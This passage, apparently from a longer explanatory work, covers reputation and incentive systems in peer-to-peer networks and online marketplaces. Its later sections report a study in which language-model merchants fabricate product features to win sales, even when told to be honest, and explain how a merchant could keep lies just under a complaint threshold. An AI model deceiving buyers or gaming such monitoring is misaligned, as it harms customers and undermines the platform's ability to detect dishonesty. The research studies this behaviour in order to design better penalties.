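c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0).

Each rater's ratings add up to 1, so nobody can gain influence by claiming thousands of good downloads. One drawback is that a known cheat and a stranger both get a rating of zero.

Third, the algorithm weights each rating by the rater's trust score, on the assumption that peers who send honest files also give honest ratings. Because that score depends on ratings from others, the algorithm starts with provisional values and repeats the calculation until they settle. This took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

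Fourth, it reserves a share of trust, a, for a few *pre-trusted* peers, such as the network's founders. Peer k's trust is then

t_k = (1 − a) Σ_j c_jk t_j + a p_k,

where p_k is peer k's portion of the reserved share and is zero for ordinary peers. Without this step, a group of attackers who rated only each other could accumulate trust and never pass any back. It also puts EigenTrust outside Cheng and Friedman's proof about Sybil attacks.

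Suppose a network has three peers and a = 0.2. A is pre-trusted, B is honest, and C usually sends fakes.

| Rater | Local ratings | Ratings after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| A | B: 9 good, 1 bad = 8; C: 5 bad = −5 | B: 1; C: 0 |
| B | A: 6 good = 6; C: 3 good, 1 bad = 2 | A: 0.75; C: 0.25 |
| C | B: claims 900 good = 900 | B: 1 |

The three equations are t_A = 0.8 × 0.75t_B + 0.2, t_B = 0.8 × (t_A + t_C) and t_C = 0.8 × 0.25t_B. Solving them gives trust scores of 0.47 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.09 for C. C's claim of 900 good downloads adds only 0.07 to B's score because C's own score is so low.

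Each peer's score is calculated and stored by several other peers rather than by the peer itself, which rules out KaZaA's problem. A majority vote settles any disagreement. Kamvar and colleagues note that a group making up more than 40 percent of the network could influence the votes.

### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust only in simulations. When 40 percent of peers were malicious and worked together, about 87 percent of downloads were fake if peers chose their sources at random, compared with about 10 percent if they used EigenTrust. The first figure is high partly because the simulated attackers connected to the busiest peers and answered an unusually large share of requests. The fake downloads that remained with EigenTrust were mostly due to honest peers sometimes passing on bad files by mistake.

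More careful attackers did better. In a network where about a quarter of the peers were malicious, 28 percent of downloads were fake when the attackers sent real files half the time. Attackers could also divide the work, with some sending only real files to earn trust, which they passed on to accomplices who sent only fakes. This group needed about 400 real uploads to get 5,000 fake files downloaded, whereas attackers who each mixed real files with fakes needed more than 1,000 real uploads to do the same.

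The three-peer example shows why accomplices are effective. If B continues to send A good files but gives its whole rating to C, B's trust stays at 0.44, C's rises from 0.09 to 0.36, and A's falls to 0.20. C is then more trusted than A, even though C has never sent A a good file.

New peers start with no trust, so Kamvar and colleagues set a 10 percent chance that a download will come from one of the peers with a score of zero. Anyone who can create thousands of names can take most of that 10 percent and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest requiring some effort to create each new name, such as solving a puzzle that is difficult for computers.

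The improvement in these simulations comes from peers choosing more trusted sources, because the attackers follow fixed scripts and cannot change their behaviour. When peers always chose the most trusted source, one peer handled almost every request it could answer. To spread the load, the researchers had peers choose at random, with better odds for more trusted sources. They also propose giving trusted peers faster connections to encourage sharing, but they did not test whether this would change anyone's behaviour.

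### BitTorrent with and without a ledger

BitTorrent reduces free riding without a public record. It splits a file into pieces, which the people downloading it exchange with each other. Each user's program uploads mainly to the peers that have recently sent it data fastest. This rule, called *tit-for-tat*, needs no reports from third parties because each program can measure what it receives.

Tit-for-tat stops working when the download finishes. A user with the complete file needs nothing more from the swarm and can leave at once. Those who stay and upload are called *seeders*, and those still downloading are *leechers*. BitTorrent's own rules don't reward seeding, and a user who has seeded one file gets no credit for it when downloading the next.

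Private BitTorrent communities fill this gap by keeping records. Each member must have an account, and a central server called a *tracker* logs how much they upload and download. A member's *sharing ratio* is their total uploads divided by their total downloads. A community might require a ratio of at least 0.7, warn members who fall below it, and then stop them from downloading or expel them. Some communities instead use a credit balance, where uploading a gigabyte earns one credit and downloading a gigabyte uses one.

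In late 2009, Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues, in *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, measured more than 500,000 peers in two public communities and three private ones:

| Community | Rule | Median download speed (kbps) | Seeders per leecher | Median seeding time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay (public) | None | 333 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| EZTV (public) | None | 294 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
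| TVTorrents (private) | Credit balance of zero or more | 1,362 | 104.5 | 17.9 |
| TorrentLeech (private) | Overall ratio of at least 0.4 | 1,030 | 25.4 | 16.8 |
| PolishTracker (private) | Overall ratio of at least 0.55 | 1,331 | 63.8 | 20.2 |

TorrentLeech and PolishTracker also required members to seed each file for a day or two unless they had already uploaded enough of it.

Median download speeds were three to five times higher in the private communities, and members typically seeded for much longer. In TVTorrents, seeders supplied nearly all the data once a swarm was about two hours old, so tit-for-tat became almost irrelevant.

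### Enforcement or willing sharers?

Meulpolder and colleagues conjecture that ratio enforcement is the main reason for the large number of seeders. But all three private communities were invitation-only, and people who seek out an invitation may already be keen to share. Some members of private communities also rent computers to seed around the clock. In *Peer-to-Peer System Design*, Rahman (2011) acknowledges that members may contribute out of solidarity rather than because of the rules.

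Seeding times varied little between the private communities, although their rules differed considerably. Meulpolder and colleagues infer that having a rule matters more than its details. Seeding times would also be similar if invitations brought the same kind of people to all three. Download speeds are even harder to interpret, since members of private communities may have better connections. Only 21 to 34 percent of peers in the private communities were unreachable from outside, for example because of a firewall, compared with nearly half in the public communities.

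Jia, Chen and colleagues (2014) found in *User Behaviors in Private BitTorrent Communities* that long-standing members of CHDBits, a private community, spent more time seeding, relative to downloading, than newer members did. They suggest that members become more committed over time. But CHDBits expels members who don't upload enough, so the long-standing members may seed more because those who seeded less were expelled.

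Better evidence that a ledger affects conduct comes from temporary changes in what it counts. During a "free-leech" period, a community stops counting some or all downloads against its members. In *Economics of BitTorrent communities*, Kash, Lai and colleagues studied DIME, a community for sharing concert recordings, for half a year. Members who download a new recording there can quickly make up for it by uploading it to the many others who still want it, but an old recording earns them much less credit. During a free-leech period, members shifted towards older recordings, as we would expect if the effect on their records had been putting them off.

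Invitations can't easily explain this shift, since it could happen without the community admitting different people. But the shift was in what members chose to download, and it doesn't show how much they would have uploaded without a ledger. A direct test would remove the minimum ratio for a random half of existing members and compare how long each half seeded. Uploads by both halves would still have to count in the same way, so that only the threat of expulsion differed.

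A minimum ratio also can't fully explain why some members far exceed it. Jia, Rahman and colleagues report in *Systemic risk and user-level performance in private P2P communities* that more than half of CHDBits members had ratios above 2, although the community required only 0.7. Some may have been generous or wanted status, while others may have been saving credit for future downloads.

### Why everyone can't be above average

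In a closed community, whenever one member uploads a gigabyte, another downloads it, so total uploads equal total downloads and the overall ratio is exactly 1. If one member uploads more than they download, others must download more than they upload, so members cannot raise the overall ratio by being more generous.

Suppose ten members have each downloaded 100 gigabytes and the minimum ratio is 0.7. Together they have uploaded 1,000 gigabytes. If three of them each have a ratio of 2, those three uploaded 600 gigabytes. The other seven uploaded the remaining 400, for an average ratio of 0.57. At least one of the seven must be below the minimum, even if they all leave their computers on day and night.

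This could produce a *credit squeeze*, in which members want to download but can't earn enough credit to do so. David Hales and colleagues raised this possibility in the Tribler paper *BitTorrent or BitCrunch* (2009), after examining a week of data from TVTorrents. According to Rahman's later account of the work, there were about 25 seeding sessions for every downloading session, and members' combined credit grew by an average of 28 terabytes a day. The richest tenth of members received 16 of those terabytes, and hardly any members entered or left this group from day to day.

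Rahman thinks members short of credit were seeding many files, hoping to earn some. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody tested whether extra credit would have led to more downloading. In the accompanying simulations, however, giving peers more upload capacity could slow the whole system, because credit became scarcer for some peers.

Jia and colleagues simulated the effects of too little or too much credit in a community of 1,000 members. They gave some members enough credit to download one file and the rest none. Members downloaded whenever they had enough credit and otherwise seeded.

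| Members who start with credit | Data exchanged, relative to the best run in the study | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00 | Everyone seeds and nobody can afford to download |
| 30% | 0.22 | Trade continues |
| 50% | 0.78 | Trade continues |
| 70% | 0.97 | Trade continues |
| 90% | 0.00 | Everyone wants to download and nobody seeds |

Jia and colleagues compare these two failures to what happened at a babysitting co-operative in Washington, whose members paid each other in coupons. At first, most parents wanted to save coupons, so they offered to babysit but rarely went out. After the co-operative issued more coupons, most parents felt they had enough and stopped offering to babysit.

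A minimum upload-to-download ratio below 1 adds credit, because it lets members run a deficit. A member who downloads 100 gigabytes and uploads 70 leaves other members with 30 gigabytes of extra credit. Members who aim for a high ratio take credit out of circulation. In simulations with a minimum of 0.7, trade continued when 30 or 40 percent of members aimed for a ratio of 2. It stopped for lack of seeders when only 10 percent aimed that high, and for lack of credit when half did. These simulated communities admitted no new members, who would normally bring in some credit.

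### Seeding to nobody

When many people are trying to earn credit, some have nobody to upload to. In one snapshot of CHDBits, 80 percent of active swarms had no downloaders. The median member had accumulated 1,100 days of seeding and 70 days of downloading. Both figures count each file separately, so seeding ten files for one day counts as ten days.

*Fast Download but Eternal Seeding* (Jia, Rahman and colleagues, 2011) looked at members of another community, BitSoup, whose ratios were below 1. A tenth of them had spent at least half their seeding time without uploading anything. They were doing what the community asked, but their ratios did not improve during that time.

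Members with slow connections are at a particular disadvantage. To reach a ratio of α after downloading a file of size F, a member must upload αF. If seeders supply all the data, this takes αF/u hours at an average upload speed of u. When there are plenty of seeders, each one's speed is roughly proportional to their connection's capacity, so a member with a quarter of the capacity has to seed for four times as long. The 2011 simulations gave the same result when 30 percent of members aimed for high ratios.

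In the largest CHDBits swarm that Jia and colleagues (2014) examined, members who started seeding early uploaded more, while the total time they spent seeding made little difference. Some members had spent less time seeding than downloading but still kept their ratios high enough to stay. These "gamers" typically uploaded much faster than other members, and the researchers think the gamers knew which swarms to join and when.

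A sharing ratio accurately records how much data a member has uploaded relative to what they downloaded, but it is a poor measure of willingness to share. A member with a ratio of 0.6 may have disconnected after every download, or may have offered files for weeks without anyone downloading them. Expelling members for low ratios may therefore remove willing seeders as well as free riders.

### Bonus credits

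A community can relieve a squeeze by giving more credit for uploads than it deducts for downloads. During the week that Hales and colleagues studied, TVTorrents gave 1.5 credits for each byte uploaded and deducted one for each byte downloaded. In the example with ten members, a similar bonus would raise total credited uploads from 1,000 to 1,500 gigabytes. If the top three still had credit for 200 gigabytes each, the other seven would average 129 and could all meet the minimum.

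In Rahman's simulations, the bonus eased the credit squeeze. But a bonus on every upload gives the most to members who already upload the most, and if credit keeps accumulating, members eventually have little reason to seed. Meulpolder and colleagues, who studied TVTorrents later in 2009, report that the site gave the higher rate only for files with too few seeders, so the extra credit went where another seeder would be useful.

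Free-leech periods also add credit, since uploaders earn it while downloaders pay nothing. Jia and colleagues warn that members may learn to wait for these periods and download little in between. In their 2011 paper they propose several permanent changes to the rules instead:

- Uploads by members with ratios below 1 could count for up to twice as much.
- Members could qualify for their next download by seeding for long enough, even if nobody wanted the file.
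- The credit charged for a download could fall as the number of seeders per leecher rises.

All three rules shortened seeding times in simulations but made downloads somewhat slower. Charging less for files with many seeders worked best, cutting seeding times to about a thousandth of what they had been. The simulated members kept the same goals under every rule, but real members might respond differently. If seeding time counted, for example, some might leave their computers on but limit their upload speed to almost nothing.

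### Collusion in Maze

Any reward for uploading also gives people a reason to fake uploads. If a community awards 1.5 credits for each gigabyte uploaded and deducts one for each gigabyte downloaded, two members who send each other the same gigabyte each gain half a credit. They can repeat this without sharing anything with anyone else. One person with two accounts can do the same.

Users also gamed the points system in Maze, a Chinese file-sharing network that awarded points for uploading and deducted points for downloading. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, searched its logs and found users who had worked together to collect points. Some exchanged large amounts of data within pairs or small groups, and others appeared to use several accounts. Unlike KaZaA's users, they didn't have to falsify the record, because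 the transfers had really taken place.

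## Bonus and penalty thresholds

A private BitTorrent community with a minimum sharing ratio of 0.7 treats a member at 0.69 very differently from one at 0.71, but treats members at 0.71 and 2 alike. Many other records also have *thresholds*, which are scores at which a bonus or penalty starts or stops, such as the rating a seller needs for a badge. A threshold gives an agent a strong reason to behave well when its score is near the threshold, and little or no reason when its score is far away.

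### How a cut-off concentrates effort

Suppose that each good act costs an agent c and adds one point to its score. The agent can do one good act per round, and points never expire. Once it reaches the threshold, it receives a bonus of B in every round for ever. An agent that is d points short must pay c in each of the next d rounds before it receives anything, so going for the bonus is worth

−c(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1)) + B(γ^d + γ^(d+1) + …) = (γ^d(B + c) − c) / (1 − γ).

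The agent therefore keeps trying only if **γ^d ≥ c/(B + c)**. With γ = 0.9 and B = 3c, the right-hand side is one quarter, and the agent gives up if it is more than 13 points short. Continuing is worth 26c to an agent one point short, 3.9c to one that is 10 points short and only 0.2c at 13 points. An agent 14 points short would lose 0.8c by trying, but if somebody gave it one free point, it would work for the other 13.

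An agent stops trying once it passes the bonus threshold, because more points bring no more money and it can't lose the bonus. Only agents between 1 and 13 points short of the threshold have any reason to behave well. This band shrinks to 2 points when agents are less patient (γ = 0.5) and grows to 137 when they are more patient (γ = 0.99).

A penalty threshold leaves a similar gap. If each bad act removes a point and the penalty starts at zero points, an agent with 20 points can cheat many times before the penalty applies. Clark and colleagues' limit on recorded defections has the same weakness if it is set too high.

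### Upkeep, tiers and gradual rewards

One way to stop agents from coasting is to require those above the threshold to do one good act per round or lose the next bonus. Skipping a round saves c but loses a bonus worth γB, or 2.7c, so the agent keeps doing good acts indefinitely. But the requirement reduces the bonus's net value to B − c per round, which makes it less attractive to agents still below the threshold. They try only if γ^d ≥ c/B, so in the example they give up when they are more than 10 points below the threshold, instead of 13.

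Splitting a bonus across several thresholds can motivate agents that are too far from a single one. If the only threshold is at 15 points, a newcomer with no points never starts. If there are instead thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 points, each adding c per round to the bonus, the newcomer finds it worthwhile to reach the first, then the second and then the third. But each threshold offers less. An agent that gives up 2c with each good act would work through the last five points for a bonus of 3c, but not for the final increase of c.

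A continuous reward has no threshold. For example, a platform could compute each new score as 90 percent of the old score plus 10 percent of the latest result, which counts as 1 for a good act and 0 otherwise, and pay 3c per round times the score. A good act then raises the next payment by 0.3c, the one after by 0.27c, and so on. The discounted total of these increases is 1.42c, whatever the agent's current score, so an agent with a cost of c always behaves well. An agent with a cost of 1.5c never does, although it would have behaved well to earn the original bonus when it was up to 10 points short of the threshold.

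| Rule (γ = 0.9, largest reward 3c per round) | Which agents try | What they do at the top |
|---|---|---|
| One line, permanent bonus | Up to 13 points short | Stop |
| One line, one good act per round to keep the bonus | Up to 10 points short | Continue |
| Three lines five points apart, c per round each | Up to 17 points short of the top line | Stop |
| Reward proportional to recent conduct | All | Continue |

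These calculations assume that agents know the exact threshold and control their own scores. Sellers in real markets often know the rule, but their scores also depend on couriers and customers.

### When eBay raised the bar

In September 2009, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to get. Powersellers needed at least 98 percent positive feedback and an average of 4.6 out of 5 in the detailed ratings. The new badge also required that no more than about 0.5 percent of a seller's transactions receive very low ratings or disputes. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 percent to 4 percent. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) used this change to study how a stricter threshold affects a market.

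Their model has good sellers, bad sellers and middling ones who could, at some cost, become good. If middling quality is enough for the badge, no middling seller has a reason to improve, because buyers pay every badged seller the same price. A stricter badge excludes these sellers unless they improve. Those who can improve cheaply do so, and the others go without the badge.

To test this, the researchers compared about 400 product categories. The new rules disqualified under 10 percent of badged sellers in some categories and as many as half in others, so any effect should have been larger where more sellers lost their badges. The researchers measured quality by the share of all transactions that ended in positive feedback, the effective percentage that Nosko and Tadelis proposed.

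The table shows how much more existing sellers improved in the more affected categories. A figure of 0.121 means that quality rose by about 1.2 percentage points more in a category where the share of badged sellers disqualified by the new rules was 10 percentage points higher. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Sellers | Three months before and after | Six months before and after | Months 7 to 12 after |
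|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the badge | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.107* |
| Lost the badge (all) | −0.018 | 0.043* | 0.086* |
| Lost it and regained it within three months | 0.084* | 0.121* | 0.134* |
| Lost it and did not regain it within three months | −0.044 | 0.005 | 0.051* |
| Had no badge before or after | −0.012 | 0.007 | 0.051 |

The sellers who regained the badge improved most, as we would expect if the threshold motivated those within reach of it. But sellers had to do well to regain the badge, so this comparison partly selects for the result. The row for everyone who lost the badge is more reliable, because the researchers assigned sellers to that group using their records from before the change. It shows a smaller, later improvement. Sellers who kept the badge also improved in the later months, perhaps because the new rules left them less room for error.

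For existing sellers as a whole, the improvement was not significant. Hui and colleagues conclude that much of the gain in quality among new sellers probably came from selection. More sellers entered the affected categories in the first six months, and these entrants were better on average. The best were better than before, and there were signs that the worst were worse. The model predicts both, since a stricter badge is worth more to excellent sellers and lacking one carries less stigma. The AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) quotes Hui's advice that a ride-hailing platform might do better to lower its standard, since its customers don't need a superstar driver.

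Over three months, sellers who kept the badge saw their prices for identical products rise by about 5 percent relative to the average, while the prices of those who lost it fell slightly. Badge holders also got a 20 percent discount on eBay's commission and a higher position in search results. So where sellers did improve, they were responding to eBay's own rewards as well as to buyers reading the record.

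### Aiming for the line

eBay changed the badge again in February 2016. Until then, a seller could have problems with at most 2 percent of transactions, and these included negative feedback and low ratings. The new rule counted only cancellations by the seller and disputes that eBay had to settle against the seller, and allowed 0.5 percent. A separate limit of 5 percent applied to late deliveries, which eBay now judged mainly from tracking data.

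Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that six months later sellers had improved on the measures that still counted. Sellers who were just short of the new standard at the time of eBay's announcement improved much more than those who had just met it. This matches the pattern in the worked example, and luck can't easily explain it, because the two groups had almost the same records.

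The researchers point out that a more precise measure has two opposing effects on effort. Sellers have more reason to try when they can't lose the badge over a courier's mistake, but they can also aim to do just enough to keep it. Suppose a seller has problems with 0.4 percent of its orders on average, just inside the limit of 0.5 percent. With 400 orders in the period that eBay checks, bad luck would put it over the limit about 22 percent of the time. With 10,000 orders, the risk is only about 5 percent. A small seller therefore has to be more careful than the rule requires, while a large one can stay close to the limit.

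A seller that concentrates on the badge may also neglect whatever the badge doesn't count. Interviewed in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, Sifat and Alam (2026) advise platforms to watch for sellers clustering at the threshold and for falling quality in areas the platforms don't measure, and to change the criteria when necessary. They also suggest giving badges to individual listings, so that small sellers can qualify without a long sales history.

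eBay rechecks every seller each month, which makes its badge an example of an upkeep requirement. Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, introduced a badge of this kind alongside its permanent grades. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Can “Gold Medal” Online Sellers Earn Gold?*, studied this "Gold Medal" badge, which reflects current performance instead of a lifetime total. The University of Iowa (2020) reports that earning the badge raised sales by 4.4 percent in the first 15 days and keeping it raised them by 9.3 percent in later periods, while losing it cut them by 8 percent. These figures show that sellers had a reason to keep the badge, but not whether they became more careful.

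*From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) studies a field experiment in which a large marketplace with two tiers added a third that was easier to reach than the top one and depended less on a seller's history. Earlier research that Hui, Jin and Liu cite found that an intermediate tier can help good sellers who are too new to have a record.

### The race for diamonds

Taobao's ordinary grades closely resemble the worked example. A seller gains a point for each positive rating and loses one for each negative rating, and a buyer who leaves no rating is counted as positive. The total places the seller in one of 20 grades, shown as hearts, diamonds and crowns. The first diamond requires 251 points and the first crown 10,001. A seller well past a cut-off would fall back below it only after many negative ratings.

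Fan, Ju and Xiao (2016), in *Reputation Premium and Reputation Management*, followed a quarter of Taobao's sellers for 14 months in 2010 and 2011. For established sellers, going up one grade raised monthly revenue by about 38 percent, while one more point within a grade raised it by about 0.004 percent, so almost all the reward for a higher score came at the cut-offs between grades.

When new sellers went up a grade, by contrast, their transactions rose by 5 percent, but their revenue per transaction fell by 3 percent and their total monthly revenue by about 17 percent. The researchers attribute this to new sellers cutting prices to collect ratings faster, which Taobao users call the "race for diamonds". In one group of newcomers that the researchers followed over time, those who reached the first diamond began to earn more from further grades.

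These results fit the idea that sellers accept losses now for a bonus later. However, Fan and colleagues measured what happened after sellers went up a grade. They did not measure how sellers' behaviour changed as they approached the next one, so we can't tell whether a seller with 240 points tries harder than one with 160. The extra effort also went into selling more, not necessarily into treating each customer better. The share of positive ratings was about 99.5 percent for both new and established sellers.

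Competing for a higher grade may not benefit the sellers who do it. Among established sellers, one more grade raised the chance of still being in business a year later by about 9 percentage points. For new sellers, the estimated effect was negative but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### A penalty that allows for mistakes

If a platform penalises sellers for every complaint, honest sellers suffer too, because some customers complain by mistake. For their simulated marketplace, Yang and colleagues designed the Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP), which tolerates a certain number of complaints.

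The language-model merchants were given products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, then wrote a listing. Any feature it added that the product didn't have counted as a fabrication. When the prompt stressed competition, between 63 and 80 percent of the features that merchants added were false, even though the prompt also included an instruction to be honest. When language-model buyers chose between an honest listing and one with false features added, they picked the false one at least 80 percent of the time.

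The platform can't check what is true. It sees only D, the share of a merchant's customers who complain in a given round. The merchant's reputation, r, lies between 0 and 1 and appears as a rating of up to five stars. In each round, r recovers part of the way towards 1, and the platform then subtracts

**c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).**

Here c is the overall strength of the penalty, whereas earlier it was the cost of a good act. The last part of the formula is a *deadband*, a range of complaints low enough to be treated as noise. The penalty is zero when D is below τ and grows in proportion to the excess above τ, so a merchant barely over the threshold loses almost nothing, while an eBay seller barely over the limit loses the whole badge.

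The deadband protects honest merchants because the only complaints against them are mistaken. In the simulation, about 5 percent of satisfied customers complain and τ is about 7.5 percent, so an honest merchant normally stays below τ. Without a deadband, it would lose a little reputation in every round. For example, with c = 1, no adjustment for reputation and a recovery of a quarter of the lost reputation per round, it would stay at four stars indefinitely. A platform can estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, if enough merchants are nearly honest.

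Penalties rise with a merchant's reputation because customers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. The researchers assume that misled customers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no stars as about one with five. To compensate, they set λ to 3.6, which multiplies the penalty by 4.6 for a five-star merchant. A real platform would have to measure this ratio of complaint rates, for example by auditing some claims.

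Yang and colleagues compared CARP with no penalty, a flat penalty and several established ways of scoring or monitoring sellers. This is how much of its normal sales an honest merchant kept under each:

| Policy | How it treats complaints | Honest sales kept |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ignores them | 100% |
| Flat penalty | Subtracts three times the complaint rate | 91% |
| EWMA | Gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
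| Beta reputation | Averages the whole history | 96% |
| CUSUM | Adds up excess complaints and acts when the total crosses a line | 96% |
| CARP without the deadband | Penalises every complaint, more severely at high reputation | 89% |
| CARP | Penalises only complaints above τ | 100% |

CARP also produced the lowest combined harm to customers and honest merchants with all four language models tested. The protection might be weaker in a market with few sales. If an honest merchant has 20 customers in a round, two mistaken complaints would exceed 7.5 percent, and this would happen about a quarter of the time.

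### Lies that fit inside the deadband

Complaints that the platform ignores also give liars some room. A merchant can tell just enough lies to keep its complaint rate at τ. If satisfied customers complain with probability p₀ and misled ones with probability p₁, the share of customers it can mislead without penalty is

(τ − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀).

For example, if 5 percent of satisfied customers and 60 percent of misled ones complain, a merchant can mislead 4.5 percent of its customers without consequence. Under their standard settings, Yang and colleagues put the harm from a perfectly calculating liar at 0.023, or about 2 customers in 100. The harm rises to 0.088 when only 30 percent of misled customers complain, and to 0.125 when satisfied customers complain four times as often as usual. If misled customers complain at a rate no higher than τ, the merchant can mislead any number of them without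 consequence.

Raising the severity for trusted merchants doesn't help here, because the penalty being multiplied is zero. In the example, if 60 percent of misled customers complain about a merchant with no stars, the researchers' ratio of 4.6 implies that only 13 percent complain about one with five stars. By the same formula, the five-star merchant could mislead 31 percent of its customers before incurring any penalty. The deadband could therefore let the most trusted merchants mislead the largest share of their customers without penalty. Yang and colleagues' worst-case figures don't include this effect, because they use a single complaint rate for all merchants.

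The language models were much worse at exploiting the deadband than a perfect calculator. The researchers told some merchants to stay just below the small rate of complaints that the platform forgave, without telling them the rate. These merchants far exceeded it. Between 47 and 77 percent of the features they added were false, and their reputations collapsed. They still misled 24 to 35 percent of customers under CARP. Under CUSUM, which penalises a merchant only when its running total crosses a threshold, they misled 52 to 71 percent, because they could keep selling between penalties. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and a more capable model with more rounds to practise might learn how many complaints the platform forgives.

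### Does the penalty change what merchants write?

CARP could protect customers through selection alone, because merchants with low ratings sell less. Yang and colleagues ran four versions of the market, with 30 merchants over six rounds, to test whether merchants also changed their behaviour.

Lying lowered a merchant's rating in versions C and D but not in A and B. In version D, a merchant whose rating fell in a round then received a note about the fall, which the researchers call Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction (SPARC). After the same round, the corresponding merchants in versions B and C received a placebo note of similar length that asked them to review their wording and workflow.

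| Version | Does lying lower the rating? | Note | Share of added features that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | Starting point |
| B | No | Placebo | Within 4 percentage points of A |
| C | Yes | Placebo | About the same as B |
| D | Yes | SPARC | 17 to 62 percentage points lower than B |

C differs from B only in the penalty, which made almost no difference. The merchants in C kept lying even though they could see their ratings and sales and were told in their instructions that sales depended on reputation. Comparing D with C shows that nearly all the improvement came from replacing the placebo with the SPARC note.

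Fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which lied the most. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two commercial models. These results are for a version of SPARC that keeps reminding the merchant of its first fall in rating. When the reminder appeared only in the round after a fall, merchants became honest until their ratings recovered and then started lying again.

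Yang and colleagues describe the change as self-interested, because the note contains nothing about honesty or false claims, and merchants whose ratings can't fall never receive it. But merchants who receive the note are also told that the fall was caused by whatever they changed in their last listing, and are instructed to "Reverse that specific change this round." The longer-lasting version includes an instruction not to bring the change back. The placebo contains no diagnosis or instruction, so some of the improvement may come from merchants doing as they were told. A further test could show merchants the fall in rating and sales and leave them to work out the cause. Another could send the SPARC note to merchants whose ratings had not fallen, to see whether they obey it anyway.

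Explaining the rule in advance was much less effective. In another test, every round's prompt included a warning that claims a merchant couldn't back up would lead to complaints, a lower rating and fewer sales. Many merchants gave this as a reason to withdraw a claim, but about half of the features they added were still false, compared with 6 to 31 percent with SPARC. Recognising the incentive in writing was evidently not enough to make these models act on it.

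These merchants mostly failed to connect their losses with their own conduct until they received a note explaining the link. This helps reconcile two earlier results. Jung and colleagues told models only that their moves would go on record and found a small effect, whereas Zhu and colleagues spelled out the future consequences and found a large effect in some models. Whether a penalty works may therefore depend as much on the software around a model as on the penalty itself.

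When sales fall, a merchant's operator has a reason to install something like SPARC, even if the model never connects the fall to its own behaviour. A platform could also help by telling each merchant which claims customers complained about. Human sellers on eBay can already read customers' complaints and work out what went wrong.

### Marks that no agent crossed

In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 GPT-4 agents that bid for household tasks over 50 rounds. A program on a blockchain assigned the tasks and tracked the agents' reputations, which all started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended between 0.429 and 0.558. The researchers report that no agent rose above a "high-performance threshold" of 0.8 or fell below a "critical underperformance boundary" of 0.3, and suggest that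 the system had reached a moderate equilibrium.

The two thresholds appear only in the discussion of the results, and no rule in the system attaches a bonus or penalty to them. An agent's chance of getting a task varies continuously with its reputation, through a formula much like the one Kumal and colleagues use. If reputation has a weight of 1 in that formula, the best-rated agent at the end had only about 14 percent better odds than an otherwise identical agent with the worst rating. Kumal and colleagues do use a real threshold in their rule for excluding faulty agents.

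The agents also had little control over their reputations. A simulator used an agent's skills and workload to determine whether each task succeeded, so the agent couldn't improve its chances by taking more care. It could only choose which tasks to bid for. Agents did become more selective, bidding on 92 percent of tasks in the first round and 55 percent from round 40 on. This isn't evidence that they were protecting their reputations, because they bid whenever a formula that included their workload, skills and chance of getting the task gave a positive value.

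The reported scores are also hard to reconcile with the other results. Each new reputation is a weighted average of the old one and the score for the latest task. Agents started at 0.5 and the average task scored 0.82, so most reputations should have risen, yet the final average was 0.488. In an example from round 31, three agents have reputations of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84, and the last is above the threshold that reportedly no agent crossed.

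Even when a threshold carries a real bonus or penalty, agents may fail to cross it for opposite reasons. If no agent falls below a penalty threshold, the penalty may be deterring all of them, or they may never have been tempted. If none reaches a bonus threshold, it may be so far away that they have all given up, like the agent 14 points short in the worked example. Agents that respond to a threshold tend to score just on the right side of it, so a cluster of scores there suggests that it affects them. In Qi and colleagues' study, the best-rated agent finished 0.24 below the upper threshold and the worst-rated 0.13 above the lower one, so there was no such cluster. A better test would attach a real bonus to 0.8 for some agents and to 0.6 for others, tell them all the rule, and let them choose how much care to take. If the threshold matters, agents with scores just under 0.6 should work harder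 when the bonus starts at 0.6 than when it starts at 0.8.

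## Whether the record can be trusted

Badges, bans and star ratings reward or punish agents for what the record shows, so they improve conduct only if the record is reliable. The record can be altered, as when an employee of a booking site deletes a guest's one-star review as a favour to the hotel's owner. It can contain false entries, such as a review by someone who never stayed at the hotel. It can also be incomplete, as when ten other unhappy guests write nothing. Cryptography can expose tampering, but it helps much less with false or missing entries.

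### How a log exposes tampering

*The Agent Record* (2026) describes an *append-only log* for software agents, in which nobody can change or remove an old entry without leaving evidence. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF. Such drafts lapse after six months at most and are not standards. This one dates from August and expires in February 2027. Its method comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, and doesn't need a blockchain. It works as follows:

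1. The registry that runs the log computes a *hash* of each entry, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the entry gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same one.
2. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who edits entry 3 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 4.
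3. The registry arranges the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log.
4. At regular intervals, such as every five minutes, the registry signs a checkpoint that contains the root, the number of entries and the time.
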